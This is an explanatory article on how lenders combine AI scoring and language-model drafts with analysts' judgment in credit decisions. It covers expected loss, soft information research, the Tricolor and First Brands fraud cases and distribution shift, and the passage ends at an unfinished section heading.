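# AI-assisted credit risk assessment: where the analyst's judgment adds to the model

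## How a loan is decided when an AI system assesses it first

Credit risk assessment is how a lender judges whether a borrower will repay and on what terms a loan is worth making. For most of the history of banking, loan officers did this using the borrower's accounts and what they knew of the borrower personally. At many lenders, an AI system now processes the application and produces a score, a recommendation or a draft report before anyone at the lender has looked at the loan. This output is the first-pass assessment. A credit analyst, called a loan officer or an underwriter at some lenders, then reviews it, and the lender decides. Analysts cost money and slow the decision down, so a lender has reason to ask whether their review leads to better loans than the first pass alone would.

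The lender decides whether to approve the loan and also sets the amount, the price (an interest rate and fees), the term (the time the borrower has to repay) and the conditions. Conditions include collateral, a personal guarantee from the owner of a business, and covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. These parts trade off against each other. A firm that is a poor risk for $500,000 may be a good one for $300,000, or for the full sum with a building pledged as collateral.

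### Expected loss

Lenders put a number on the risk with three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower fails to pay as agreed within a stated period, usually one year. Banks commonly count a borrower as in default once a material payment is more than 90 days late, or earlier if they judge full repayment unlikely. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender never gets back, after it has sold any collateral and paid the costs of recovery. Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

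expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

A $500,000 loan with a 4% probability of default (PD) and a 45% loss on default has an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.45 × $500,000, or $9,000.

The 9,000 dollars is an average across loans of this kind. Of a hundred such loans, about four default and lose about 225,000 dollars each, while the rest lose nothing. The total loss is about 900,000 dollars, so each of the hundred has to cover about 9,000 dollars of it.

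The loan's price has to cover the expected loss. Suppose the lender earns a margin of 3% a year on the loan after paying for its own funding and running costs, which is 15,000 dollars if the borrower pays. If the loan lasts one year and a borrower who defaults pays no margin, the lender expects to earn 0.96 × 15,000 dollars, less the expected loss of 9,000, which leaves 5,400 dollars. By the same arithmetic, the loan stops being worth making once the PD passes 6.25%, if the price and the loss on default stay the same.

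A lender's decision can turn out badly in two ways: it can grant a loan that then defaults (a bad approval) or refuse a borrower who would have repaid (a wrongful rejection). These names are safer than the statistical terms Type I and Type II error, which studies of lending assign in opposite ways. On the figures above, a bad approval costs 225,000 dollars and a wrongful rejection forgoes 15,000, so one bad approval uses up the margin on fifteen good loans. A bad approval shows up in the lender's accounts, but the lender never sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A bad approval doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, since at a PD of 4% about four borrowers in a hundred default even when the estimate is exactly right.

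### Two kinds of first pass

The older kind of first pass is a statistical score. The simplest form is a scorecard, a table that awards points for facts such as years in business, past late payments and the share of an overdraft already in use. The total corresponds to a PD. Developers often scale the table so that a fixed number of points, say 20, doubles the odds of repayment. A PD of 4% means odds of 24 to 1. Twenty more points raise the odds to 48 to 1, a PD of about 2%, and reduce the expected loss on the 500,000 dollar loan by roughly half.

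To set the points, a developer collects loans that the lender granted some years ago, records what the lender knew about each borrower on the day of application, and marks which ones defaulted in the following year. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the defaulters from the rest, and the developer tests the result on loans held back from the fitting. Gradient-boosted trees use the same data but don't give each fact a single weight. The procedure builds a small decision tree (has the firm traded for less than three years? if so, is its overdraft nearly full?), then a second tree fitted to the errors of the first, and so on. It then adds up the outputs of hundreds of such trees. The score can therefore reflect combinations of facts. For example, a nearly full overdraft in November may mean little for a toy shop but a good deal for an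 accountancy practice. However, nobody can check the score by adding up a column of points. Both methods learn only from borrowers whom the lender approved.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the biggest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. The ECB's slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), add that banks tended to run the new models alongside their older tools, at least at first, and that none let a model keep learning after deployment. A scoring model therefore stays the same until it is retrained, even if the economy changes.

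In the newer kind of first pass, a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, drafts the assessment. It reads the documents in the file and describes in prose what the business does, how its sales and debts have changed, where the risks lie and what the lender should do. It can use material that a scorecard has no column for, such as the notes to the accounts or a clause in a lease.

A score and a draft of this sort can both end in "approve", but a lender has to check them differently. The lender can compare a score with what happened to thousands of earlier borrowers, to see whether about 4% of those given a probability of default (PD) of 4% did default. The phrase "moderate risk" in a draft has no default rate behind it, unless the lender feeds in a PD from a separate model. Checking the draft also means checking the dozens of figures and statements its argument is built on,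 any of which may be wrong. The two can sit in one file, with the statistical model supplying the number and the language model the text around it.

### One application, from documents to signature

In an invented case, a bakery that supplies cafés wants to borrow 500,000 dollars for new ovens and a second site. The owner uploads three years of accounts, tax returns, a year of bank statements and a quotation for the ovens. The lender's software extracts the figures, fetches a credit bureau report and confirms the owner's identity. The scoring model estimates a 4% probability of default. A language model drafts a three-page recommendation to approve the loan at a margin of 3%. The analyst first opens the file after these steps are complete.

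The analyst first checks the accounts against the bank statements and finds that one large receipt, which the software had recorded as sales, was a one-off insurance payment after a fire. She corrects the entry and reruns the score, which now gives a PD of 7%. The expected loss is now 15,750 dollars, the lender can expect to lose 1,800 dollars on the deal overall, and the recommendation changes to refusal.

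The analyst can also add information that the model lacks. The bakery has signed a three-year contract with a hotel group since its last accounts, and the scoring model has no field for it. A phone call with the owner also helps her judge whether his explanation of last winter's losses is credible. Researchers call this soft information because it loses meaning when reduced to a number. The contract is hard information, since anyone could read it and draw much the same conclusion.

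Next she can adjust the terms. The owner also owns the bakery's building and is willing to pledge it. With that security, the analyst puts the loss on default at 30% instead of 45%. The PD stays at 7%, but the expected loss falls to 10,500 dollars and the deal returns to an expected gain of 3,450 dollars. She could also reduce the loan or raise its price, though a higher price would increase the bakery's payments and so may raise the PD it was meant to cover.

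Or she can override the model, which means the final decision or rating differs from the one it recommended. If the lender's system ignores the building and still recommends refusal, her approval is an override. If she enters the building, the system recalculates and the recommendation changes to approval, the lender's records will show no override, although her work changed the loan just as much. The corrected insurance payment is similar. A count of overrides therefore leaves out much of what an analyst does.

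An analyst may override the model in either direction. When she approves a borrower whom the model would refuse, lenders call it a low-side override because the score is below the cutoff. This prevents a wrongful rejection if she is right, but is a bad approval if she is wrong. When she refuses a borrower whom the model would accept, it is a high-side override, and she either prevents a bad approval or wrongly rejects the borrower. With business loans, the analyst often overrides the rating rather than the decision itself. She moves the borrower up or down a grade, which changes the loan's price and the permitted amount.

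After the review, someone with authority to commit the lender's money approves the loan. For a loan of this size, that might be the analyst, her manager or a small committee. Lawyers register the claim on the building, the owner signs, and the lender releases the money once he has met the remaining conditions.

Banks keep the loan file open until the last repayment, and they use software during that time too. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) cites an adviser at the accounting firm Baker Tilly, who said in July 2026 that banks use AI mainly for routine work on the file: refreshing the borrower's credit score, updating the value of the collateral, checking whether the property is up for sale, and matching terms across documents. He was discussing the reserves that banks hold against losses on existing loans, but an analyst preparing a new loan does much of the same work.

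### Consumer loans and corporate loans

How much of this process a loan goes through depends mostly on its size. On a 5,000 dollar consumer loan with the same PD and the same loss on default as before, the expected loss is 90 dollars. An hour of an analyst's time could easily cost more than her judgment would save. Lenders also have huge numbers of such loans to learn from. So they use the score to decide most of them automatically, and send a person only those that are near the cutoff or have something odd in them.

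Lenders handle a 50 million dollar loan to a manufacturer differently. With a 1% probability of default and a 45% loss on default, the expected loss is only 225,000 dollars, but an actual default would cost 22.5 million. Few companies of that kind default in any year, so there is little data for building a statistical model. An analyst spends days or weeks on a credit memo, the written case for or against the loan, and a committee of senior lenders questions it before deciding. The model's rating is one of several pieces of evidence they consider. Small-business loans fall in between, and lenders differ a good deal in how they treat them.

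The banks' answers to the ECB fit this pattern. People made the decisions with support from AI scores, except on small retail loans, where decisions were "sometimes" automated according to one slide and "often" according to another. Larger, riskier or more complex applications got more human oversight. However, the banks meant different things by a human in the loop. The ECB charted nine banks' answers on credit scoring. Four said that the AI supports the decision without making it, one said that staff manually review the AI's decisions, one had no human in the loop and three gave some other answer. In some cases, people only explained decisions to customers who asked. The ECB reported the banks' own descriptions without assessing them.

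### How widely lenders use each kind

The firmest figures on AI in credit scoring come from the same supervisor, and they are lower than general talk about AI in banking would suggest. Ten of the 13 workshop banks used it, and according to the ECB, those ten made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in production, which puts the total at around 15. Singh and colleagues drew on 2024 returns from 110 large banks, so roughly one in seven used AI for credit scoring, a higher share than in 2023.

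The one-in-seven figure counts only what banks label as AI. When Singh and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covered logistic regression, the method behind the ordinary scorecard. A bank that has scored applicants by computer for thirty years may therefore report no AI in credit scoring, and the share of lenders that use some statistical model for a first assessment is surely much higher than one in seven.

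*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research centre, gives a far larger number, with 54% of financial firms at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Fintech companies outnumbered traditional institutions by 203 to 149, and the sample also included insurers and payments companies. Participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. The 54% is a better indication of how many firms are trying the technology than of how many lenders rely on it.

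The use of language models for drafting is at an earlier stage, on the evidence so far. None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, and they gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as their reasons. There is more activity in commercial lending, but the figures come from a consultancy and are two years old. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports a survey of 44 institutions, conducted with an association of credit portfolio managers in the second half of 2024. None had fully deployed generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions, but 27% were piloting it. Drafting credit memos was among the most commonly piloted uses. More than two in five institutions said that disappointing results had slowed them down.

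The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the two main British financial regulators, published their latest survey of AI on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in the previous round, although the two rounds differed in the firms they covered and the questions they asked. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind generative tools, accounted for 17% of use cases. These figures cover every use from coding to customer service, with no separate share for lending.

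Drafted assessments are also hard to count because a tool that summarises a borrower's accounts for an analyst could fall into either of two categories. In its list of AI uses in European banks, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put the scoring of individuals under creditworthiness assessment, but the summarising of documents under internal processes, next to the preparation of meeting minutes. If banks sort their tools the same way, some language models already influence credit decisions without being counted in any figure for credit.

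In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Legal 500 reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people then made and executed, and that only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy. Approving an outcome for a customer, which would include approving a loan, was among the tasks firms were least willing to hand over. Even counting planned deployments, under 10% of firms expected agents to do such tasks, according to Lewis Silkin.

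## What loan officers know that the model does not

In the bakery case, the hotel contract was hard information because the analyst could attach it to the file for a colleague in another city to read. The owner's credibility was soft information. The analyst could write "owner credible", but the colleague would have to take her word for it.

Liberti and Petersen (2019), in their survey *Information: Hard and Soft*, describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally, with content that doesn't depend on who collects it. A bank balance of 12,400 dollars is the same whoever records it, but a grade such as "management quality: 4 out of 5" depends on the officer, because another who met the same owner might have given him a 2. A lender can store the grade in a database and feed it to a scoring model, but only someone who knows how the first officer grades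 can tell what it means.

### Why officers without authority learn less

Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, concluded that small firms with few layers of management make better use of soft information, which others cannot verify, while large hierarchies do better when staff can put information into a verifiable form and pass it up. In the working-paper version, Stein (2000) gave the example of a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. Such a borrower is the classic candidate for a character loan, which a bank makes without collateral, based on its trust in the person. The officer can put his opinion in a report, but his superiors cannot check it. They also know that he would like more money to lend, so they expect him to praise every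 borrower.

A loan officer does less research if he expects to be unable to act on it. If he runs his own small bank, he decides where its money goes and can use whatever he learns. In a large bank, somebody at head office may decide that the prospects are better in Tulsa and cut the funds for Little Rock. The Little Rock officer's research is then wasted, because he can neither lend on it nor convince anyone else to.

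Stein's model puts the incentive in a formula. An officer has two units of money and two possible loans, each equally likely to be good or poor. A good loan returns g(1) if he puts one unit into it and g(2) if he puts in both, while a poor loan returns b(1) on one unit. Without research, he gives one unit to each loan and expects g(1) + b(1) in total. With research, he can tell good from poor, and whenever he has one of each, which happens half the time, he puts both units into the good one. That raises his expected return by

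½ × [g(2) − g(1) − b(1)]

In an invented example where g(1) is 10, g(2) is 18 and b(1) is 2, the officer expects a return of 12 without research and 15 with it. He weighs his share of the extra 3 against the effort of doing the research. A 50% chance that head office will take the money away before he can lend it halves his expected gain.

Hard information changes this, because an officer who can prove that his borrowers are good can win funds from other branches. He may therefore do more research in a big bank than in a small one. But Stein expected such officers to write too many reports and gather too little of the information that they can't put in a report.

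An analyst who reviews a model's recommendation but cannot overrule it is in much the same position as the officer in Little Rock. A visit to the bakery takes an afternoon, and she has little reason to go if her manager always backs the score. The lender may later notice that its analysts rarely add anything to the model's assessment and conclude that they had no useful knowledge to add.

Evidence from banks fits the theory fairly well. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a bank that combines credit scores with soft information at several points in the process. Firms that applied at branches far from the office with final authority received less credit than firms with the same score that applied at closer branches. A likely reason is that decision-makers there gave less weight to soft information from distant branches.

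How a bank pays its officers can also affect the quality of its loans. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines an experiment in which a bank rewarded some officers for the volume of loans they made. New loans rose by 31% and loan size by 15%, and the officers gave more weight to hard information when they approved applications. The default rate on their loans rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no worse on paper. A scoring model that used only those recorded characteristics would have predicted no change. The officers may have stopped asking awkward questions, or the new customers they sought out may have been worse in ways that the records didn't show.

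### Four questions about the bakery

Suppose the bakery's file shows an overdraft near its limit, a pending lawsuit, a café chain that buys 30% of the bakery's output, and a 63-year-old owner. A scorecard might deduct points for some of these, but how much each one matters depends on facts that aren't in the file.

The business owner's sister paid the staff's wages in two bad months. Her transfers are on the bank statements, and software could easily mistake them for sales. Whether she would do it again depends on how much money she has left and how she gets on with her brother. A loan officer can ask her to sign a guarantee, which the lender could enforce. If she refused, the officer would learn something about whether she would help again.

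A flour supplier is suing the bakery for 60,000 dollars. The bakery may have run out of cash, or the owner may have refused to pay for a contaminated delivery. The letters between them would probably show which, but someone has to think to ask for them.

The bakery's accounts show the café chain as a large and reliable customer because they record past sales. An officer who lives in the town may have noticed that the chain is advertising for pastry cooks. If the chain is about to start baking for itself, the bakery could lose nearly a third of its sales within a year of taking the loan.

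A borrower plans to hand his business to his daughter, who will be in charge for most of the repayment period. The scoring model uses his credit record, but an officer who has watched her deal with a broken oven and an angry customer has some idea of how she will run the business.

The daughter's ability and the sister's goodwill are soft information, but the supplier's letters and the job advertisements are hard information that any colleague could check. Much of what a good officer adds is probably ordinary evidence that nobody else thought to collect.

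### Discretion at German savings banks

German savings banks give their loan officers a lot of room to use such knowledge. *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) analysed more than a million loan applications at these banks, including which ones the banks accepted and how the loans performed. It found that officers used their discretion widely and that this had a significant economic effect.

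Loan officers used discretion most with existing customers of medium credit quality. They relied on soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, such as the young. For customers with a history, including heavy users of their credit lines, they relied mainly on hard information, so part of what looks like personal judgment was a reassessment of the numbers.

Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from the rest. This is a good result for the officers if, as seems likely, the banks' rules alone would have refused these borrowers as worse risks. But the officers' choice of which applications to approve may not fully explain the result. They may already have discouraged the worst prospects from applying, in conversations that left no record. Or the rules may have been too strict, in which case looser rules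 would have achieved the same result at less cost.

Some of what a bank learns from a long relationship is account history, which a scoring model can use as well as any officer can. *What Kinds of Bank-Client Relationships Matter in Reducing Loan Defaults and Why?* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2015) found that default rates fall even if a bank only gets customers to open a savings or current account and watches it before deciding on a loan. It also found that a relationship gives customers less incentive to default, a benefit that doesn't depend on what the officer knows about them.

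### Local and remote mortgage officers

American mortgage lenders often employ loan officers in low-wage areas far from borrowers. Jiang, Lee and Maingi used this practice to study the value of local knowledge. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications* reports that they sorted millions of applications from 2018 and 2019 by whether the officer worked in the borrower's county. Local officers rejected 3.6% of applications to buy a home, compared with 5.6% for remote officers. For refinancing, the rates were 11.5% and 16.5%. Local officers' loans defaulted at a similar or slightly lower rate than remote officers' loans.

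Both local and remote officers are human, so a general human talent for judging borrowers can't explain the gap between them. Credit scores, debt levels and other standard measures explained less of local officers' decisions than of remote officers', which suggests local officers were also using something else. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of a place where a major employer prefers independent contractors to salaried staff. A local officer knows that this work is steady, while an officer elsewhere may treat a contractor's income as risky.

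The researchers estimate that a local officer raises the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, which is less than the raw gap. This amounts to about 70,000 purchase loans and nearly 200,000 refinancings over the study period. The difference between local and remote officers was widest among borrowers who looked risky on paper. Among subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records, the researchers' model suggests that as many as 15% of those trying to refinance are viable but look too risky on the numbers. Local officers avoided roughly half of these wrongful rejections.

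However, borrowers don't end up with a local officer by chance. A longtime branch customer may be a safer borrower than her credit score suggests, and she is also more likely to deal with someone nearby. Any such difference that the researchers didn't account for would make local officers look better than they are. The applications also predate the use of language models in lending. An AI system could in principle find information about the contractors in local news, although according to UCLA Anderson Review there is no evidence so far that AI has mastered the use of local insight.

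### When soft information goes with worse loans

Officers can also misread what they hear. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) examines a credit union with about 140,000 customers in one American state. Its guidelines recommend rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or a debt-to-income ratio above 45%, but officers can override them. Staff record their dealings with customers in a shared system. For each loan, the paper calculates how much of what staff wrote about the borrower in the previous 45 days consisted of words that point to soft information, such as "family", "frustrated" and "I think".

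On average, loans whose files had a higher share of words conveying soft information had fewer bad outcomes, so the officers' knowledge was generally useful. On busy days the relationship reversed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share (roughly the step from a typical file to one noticeably richer in soft information) was then associated with about a 13% higher chance of delinquency and about a 10% higher chance that the credit union wrote off the loan. Soft information was also associated with worse loans just before weekends and around national holidays. Credit scores and debt ratios remained useful at such times, presumably because a distracted officer can still read a number but struggles to weigh what a customer meant by a remark about her job.

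Relying on soft information also went with worse loan outcomes when the officer had once worked in sales, and when the officer and borrower were both men. When both were men, one standard deviation more soft information went with a 53% higher chance of a write-off. That increase is relative, so if the credit union normally wrote off 1 loan in 100, the rate would rise to about 1.5 in 100.

Experience at the credit union helped officers cope with busy days, but it didn't correct the effects of a sales background or of shared gender. The harm was smaller when the approving officers had written most of the notes themselves, as one would expect if soft information loses meaning when it passes from one person to another. Officers didn't charge more for the loans that turned out worse, so they were probably unaware of the problem.

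Counting words is a crude way to measure knowledge, since an officer can write "family" without having learned anything. Customers may also seek out particular officers, so Campbell and colleagues looked separately at loans from the call centre, which receives applications when branch officers are busy and assigns them to its own officers at random. Most of the results held, though in a much smaller sample.

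### Judgment and prejudice

The result for pairs of men raises the question of how much of the officers' "judgment" is prejudice. Suppose an officer finds men more believable than women. He approves some men whose explanations are weak, and their loans default more often than his others. He also refuses some women who would have repaid, but the lender never finds out, because it observes repayment only on the loans it grants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes undue suspicion of one group much harder to detect than undue trust in another.

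The pattern of defaults at the credit union is consistent with undue trust. Campbell and colleagues suggest that male officers may find male borrowers' soft information more credible, and that this could explain why earlier researchers found that banks favoured men. They also cite research in which male officers were more likely to question the commitment of women who applied for loans.

This evidence covers gender at one lender but not race, on which American lending has a worse history. For decades, lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods where Black families lived, a practice known as redlining. UCLA Anderson Review includes which streets are becoming less desirable among the things a local officer knows, but officers who redlined could have claimed to know that too.

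Discretion over price is open to the same suspicion. *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) reports that banks use discretion widely in pricing loans to firms but little in deciding whether to grant them. Discretion matters most for small, opaque firms, in highly concentrated banking markets, and where the firm is far from the lender. An officer is unlikely to know a distant firm well, and a firm with few other banks to turn to will often pay more, so some of this discretion probably reflects bargaining power rather than risk.

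Removing all discretion would also have drawbacks. Young customers without a credit history in Germany, and Americans who looked risky on paper, could get loans because an officer could look past the score. A lender could instead ask the officer to name the fact behind each override and to treat later borrowers the same way when the same fact applies. The officer could cite "his sister has paid the wages twice", but not "he seems solid". The lender would have more paperwork and, if Stein is right, would lose knowledge that officers can't document.

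### What models can learn from officers

Language models have made loan officers' notes usable as data. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,460 short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to very small businesses in 2008 and 2009. Each file held 31 recorded attributes of the borrower and a loan officer's written assessment. Models that used both predicted default better than models that used only the attributes. The researchers then had ChatGPT analyse each assessment and write a refined version, and models that used these versions did better still in most cases. ChatGPT's analysis of the borrower's delinquency contributed most to the improvement.

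Only 60 of the loans defaulted, so a few borrowers could have changed the result. The gain also depended on the officers, because ChatGPT refined what they had already learned and written down. A bank that stopped sending officers to meet its borrowers would soon have no such notes to give it.

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, trained algorithms to imitate the managers who adjust a model's ratings. Their data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each borrower from 1, the safest, to 15, and a manager then set the final rating. Managers changed the scorecard's rating frequently, sometimes by as much as six grades, and more often towards higher risk than lower. The algorithms were given the bank's financial data and soft information that staff had recorded, such as the quality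 of the borrower's management. They reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, relying mostly on the financial data.

Much of the managers' intuition, then, was a regular response to facts already in the bank's databases. A lender could automate these adjustments, but it would first want to know whether they were any good. Harding and Vasconcelos did not address that question, partly because their data contained only 359 defaults. They did find that some of the adjustments depended on which manager handled the file. An algorithm trained to copy managers will copy such habits too, along with any tendency to trust men more than women. The data also omitted changes that managers made before the scorecard ran, such as substituting their own valuation of a property. The bakery analyst's correction of the insurance payment would have been missing for the same reason.

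The algorithms got fewer than one rating in twenty wrong. In some of those cases the manager may have been careless, and in others he may have known something that nobody had entered in a database. More computing power won't recover information that was never recorded. If no officer asked what a lawsuit was about, the file holds only a claimant and a sum for a language model to summarise.

Officers also leave things out on purpose. Campbell and colleagues cite research by Hertzberg and others, who found that officers' reports were more accurate and contained more bad news when the officers expected a colleague to take over their borrowers. A model trained on reports from officers who expected to keep their borrowers would learn from reports that make those borrowers look better than they are. Once officers know that a model uses their notes, they also have a reason to find out which phrases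 improve a borrower's rating.

A lender could have an AI system ask the borrower the missing questions, and a language model might well suggest asking about the lawsuit. But the answers would still come from a man who wants to borrow 500,000 dollars, may not know what the café chain is planning, and is a poor judge of his own daughter. Someone else has to notice these things and decide they are worth recording.

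## False documents and changed conditions

A scoring model can also misjudge a borrower even when nobody needs to assess the borrower's character. It may correctly score documents that are false. Even with accurate documents, it may rely on a link between the information in them and default that has changed since its developers collected the data.

Suppose the bakery's owner had edited his bank statements to add 20,000 dollars a month in sales. The model uses the higher figure and estimates a PD of 4%. About 4% of bakeries with those sales do default, but this bakery sells less, so the estimate is wrong for it. A more accurate model would make the same mistake, since it would use the same statements.

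### Tricolor and First Brands

Two American companies that went bankrupt in September 2025 had borrowed billions on documents that prosecutors now call false. One of them, Tricolor, sold cars to people with weak credit or none and lent them the money to buy. It had about 65 dealerships and more than 60,000 outstanding car loans when it collapsed, according to The Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026). It funded the loans with short-term credit from banks and investment firms, then bundled them and sold them to investors as bonds. Its lenders therefore relied on Tricolor for data about thousands of small loans.

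In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Tricolor's executives pledged the same collateral to several lenders and altered records so that nearly worthless loans appeared to meet the lenders' requirements. According to prosecutors, by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil case a year later. Its announcement, in Newsfile's *SEC Charges Former Executives With Fraud* (2026), also alleges that Tricolor told bond investors that nobody else had a claim on the loans behind their bonds.

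Pledging collateral twice raises the loss given default, which a model of the probability of default doesn't measure. For example, a lender might advance $80,000 against an unpaid invoice for $100,000. If the borrower defaults, the lender collects from the borrower's customer and loses nothing. If two lenders have each advanced $80,000 against that invoice, the one with the prior claim still recovers everything, but the other gets only the remaining $20,000 and loses $60,000, or 75% of its advance.

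First Brands, a car parts maker in Cleveland, raised money partly through factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices at a discount to a finance firm called a factor. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), alleges that the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward ran several frauds from 2018 to 2025. According to the office, staff gave factors invoices for sales that never happened, invoices with inflated amounts, and invoices already pledged elsewhere. Staff also allegedly adjusted the financial statements sent to lenders to meet Patrick James's targets, and kept private files comparing the true figures with the false ones. Companies he owned allegedly borrowed against inventory on which First Brands' main lenders already had a claim.

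When First Brands filed for bankruptcy, it had $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities. By the time its plan to pay some creditors out of future lawsuits came before a judge, it had about $143 million against nearly $6 billion of secured debt, according to *First Brands*, by the bankruptcy lawyers Cohen and Clark. The secured lenders had believed they had collateral. In August 2026 the judge rejected the plan and converted the case to a liquidation, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*.

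Tricolor's former chief financial officer and a finance executive pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2025. Its former chief operating officer did the same in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026). A former vice president of finance at First Brands has also pleaded guilty. An examiner in the company's bankruptcy found $1.4 billion of invoices with no sale behind them, according to Artvoice's *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5*, part of a series that sides with Patrick James.

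The founders' role is still contested. Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 30 June 2026, the judge kept his trial date of 19 October but held 1 February 2027 as a backup. Both James brothers also pleaded not guilty, according to Finance News Network's *First Brands Founder Pleads Not Guilty*.

People missed both schemes, though lenders' credit staff and auditors dealt with these companies for years. JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third lost money on Tricolor. The prosecutors and the SEC do not blame an AI scoring system in their announcements. The only AI the prosecutors mention is a tool that Chu allegedly suggested using to find key words for a discussion with a lender.

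Both companies got into difficulty when outsiders asked for evidence. Tricolor's lenders confronted Chu in the summer of 2025 about problems with its collateral. In a secretly recorded call that August, he said it would be a problem if an auditor came and told them to "pull this up on your screen". First Brands tried to refinance its debt or sell itself the same year, but failed when it could not supply the financial information prospective lenders and buyers wanted.

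### Checking the documents against someone else's records

An analyst can check a borrower's documents against records that the borrower doesn't control. To confirm an invoice, she asks the customer named on it whether the goods arrived, how much it owes and whom it will pay. She should look up the customer's contact details herself, because a borrower who forges an invoice can also give a friend's phone number as the customer's.

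The analyst should also choose which invoices to confirm. If 10% of them are fake and she picks 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only 2% are fake, the chance falls to about 33%. Software can draw the sample, send the requests and match the replies, so a lender could confirm 200 invoices instead of 20, which raises the chance from 33% to about 98%. A person still has to chase the customers who don't answer, and decide what it means if a customer remembers a smaller order.

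Confirming invoices with customers would probably have exposed those for sales that never took place. It is a weaker test for double pledging, because a customer may not know which lenders its supplier borrows from. According to Artvoice, First Brands' customers paid First Brands, which then paid the factors. A factor paid this way sees its money arrive on time but can't tell whether it came from a customer.

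A lender can check for double pledging by searching the public registers where lenders record their claims on a borrower's property. Software can do nearly all of this work and can repeat the search every night. However, the entries are often vague. An entry that covers "all inventory" gives the next lender a reason to ask questions, but entries seldom list individual invoices or car loans, so two lenders can both appear on the register without learning that the same loan was pledged to both.

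A search also has to be run under the right name. Patrick James's own companies allegedly bought inventory from First Brands and pledged it as free of other claims. A search under those companies' names could have missed the earlier claims, because they were against First Brands. An analyst who asked where the goods came from would know to search for the seller as well.

At Tricolor, a simple program could have compared the lists of car loans that each lender received and found the duplicates in minutes. But a lender normally sees only its own list, and a better model would not have given it access to the other lenders' lists.

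The analyst found the insurance payment in the bakery's accounts by matching reported sales to bank receipts. Software does this well, pairing each deposit with an invoice by amount, date and payer, and listing any items that don't match. The lender should get the statements directly from the bank, because a PDF supplied by the borrower could have been edited.

A deposit can be genuine and still not be a customer's payment. Prosecutors allege that Patrick James sent borrowed money through a collections company outside the First Brands group and then through its subsidiaries, so that it looked like ordinary customer payments. A program that compared total deposits with total sales might have found nothing wrong. Tracing the money back would also have required the other companies' bank statements, which somebody would have had to think to request.

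Machines can do most of the matching and searching, across far more documents than an analyst could read. The analyst is more useful in deciding which outside record to get and refusing to go ahead without it. A borrower's failure to produce a document is easy to leave out of a score, but it should usually stop the loan.

### When the same facts predict something different

An honest borrower can also get the wrong score, because a scoring model's data come from past years, when conditions may have been different. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

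Sometimes only the mix of borrowers changes. A lender that starts to attract more young firms may still get good estimates if the model's training data included enough of them. A recession is harder to handle because firms with the same accounts default more often than before.

If a downturn halves every borrower's odds of repayment, the bakery's odds fall from 24:1 to 12:1, and its PD rises from 4% to 7.7%. On the original terms, the lender now expects to lose about $3,460 on the loan instead of earning $5,400, although the score hasn't changed. The lender can correct for this fairly easily because the model still ranks borrowers in the right order. On the scorecard described earlier, the lender can raise its cutoff by the 20 points that double the odds. But if the downturn closes cafés and doesn't affect accountants, the ranking is also wrong, and changing the cutoff won't fix it.

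The lender also has to find out that conditions have changed. It needs a year to learn how many of its new loans default within a year, and it keeps using the old model in the meantime.

### Car loans before and after the pandemic

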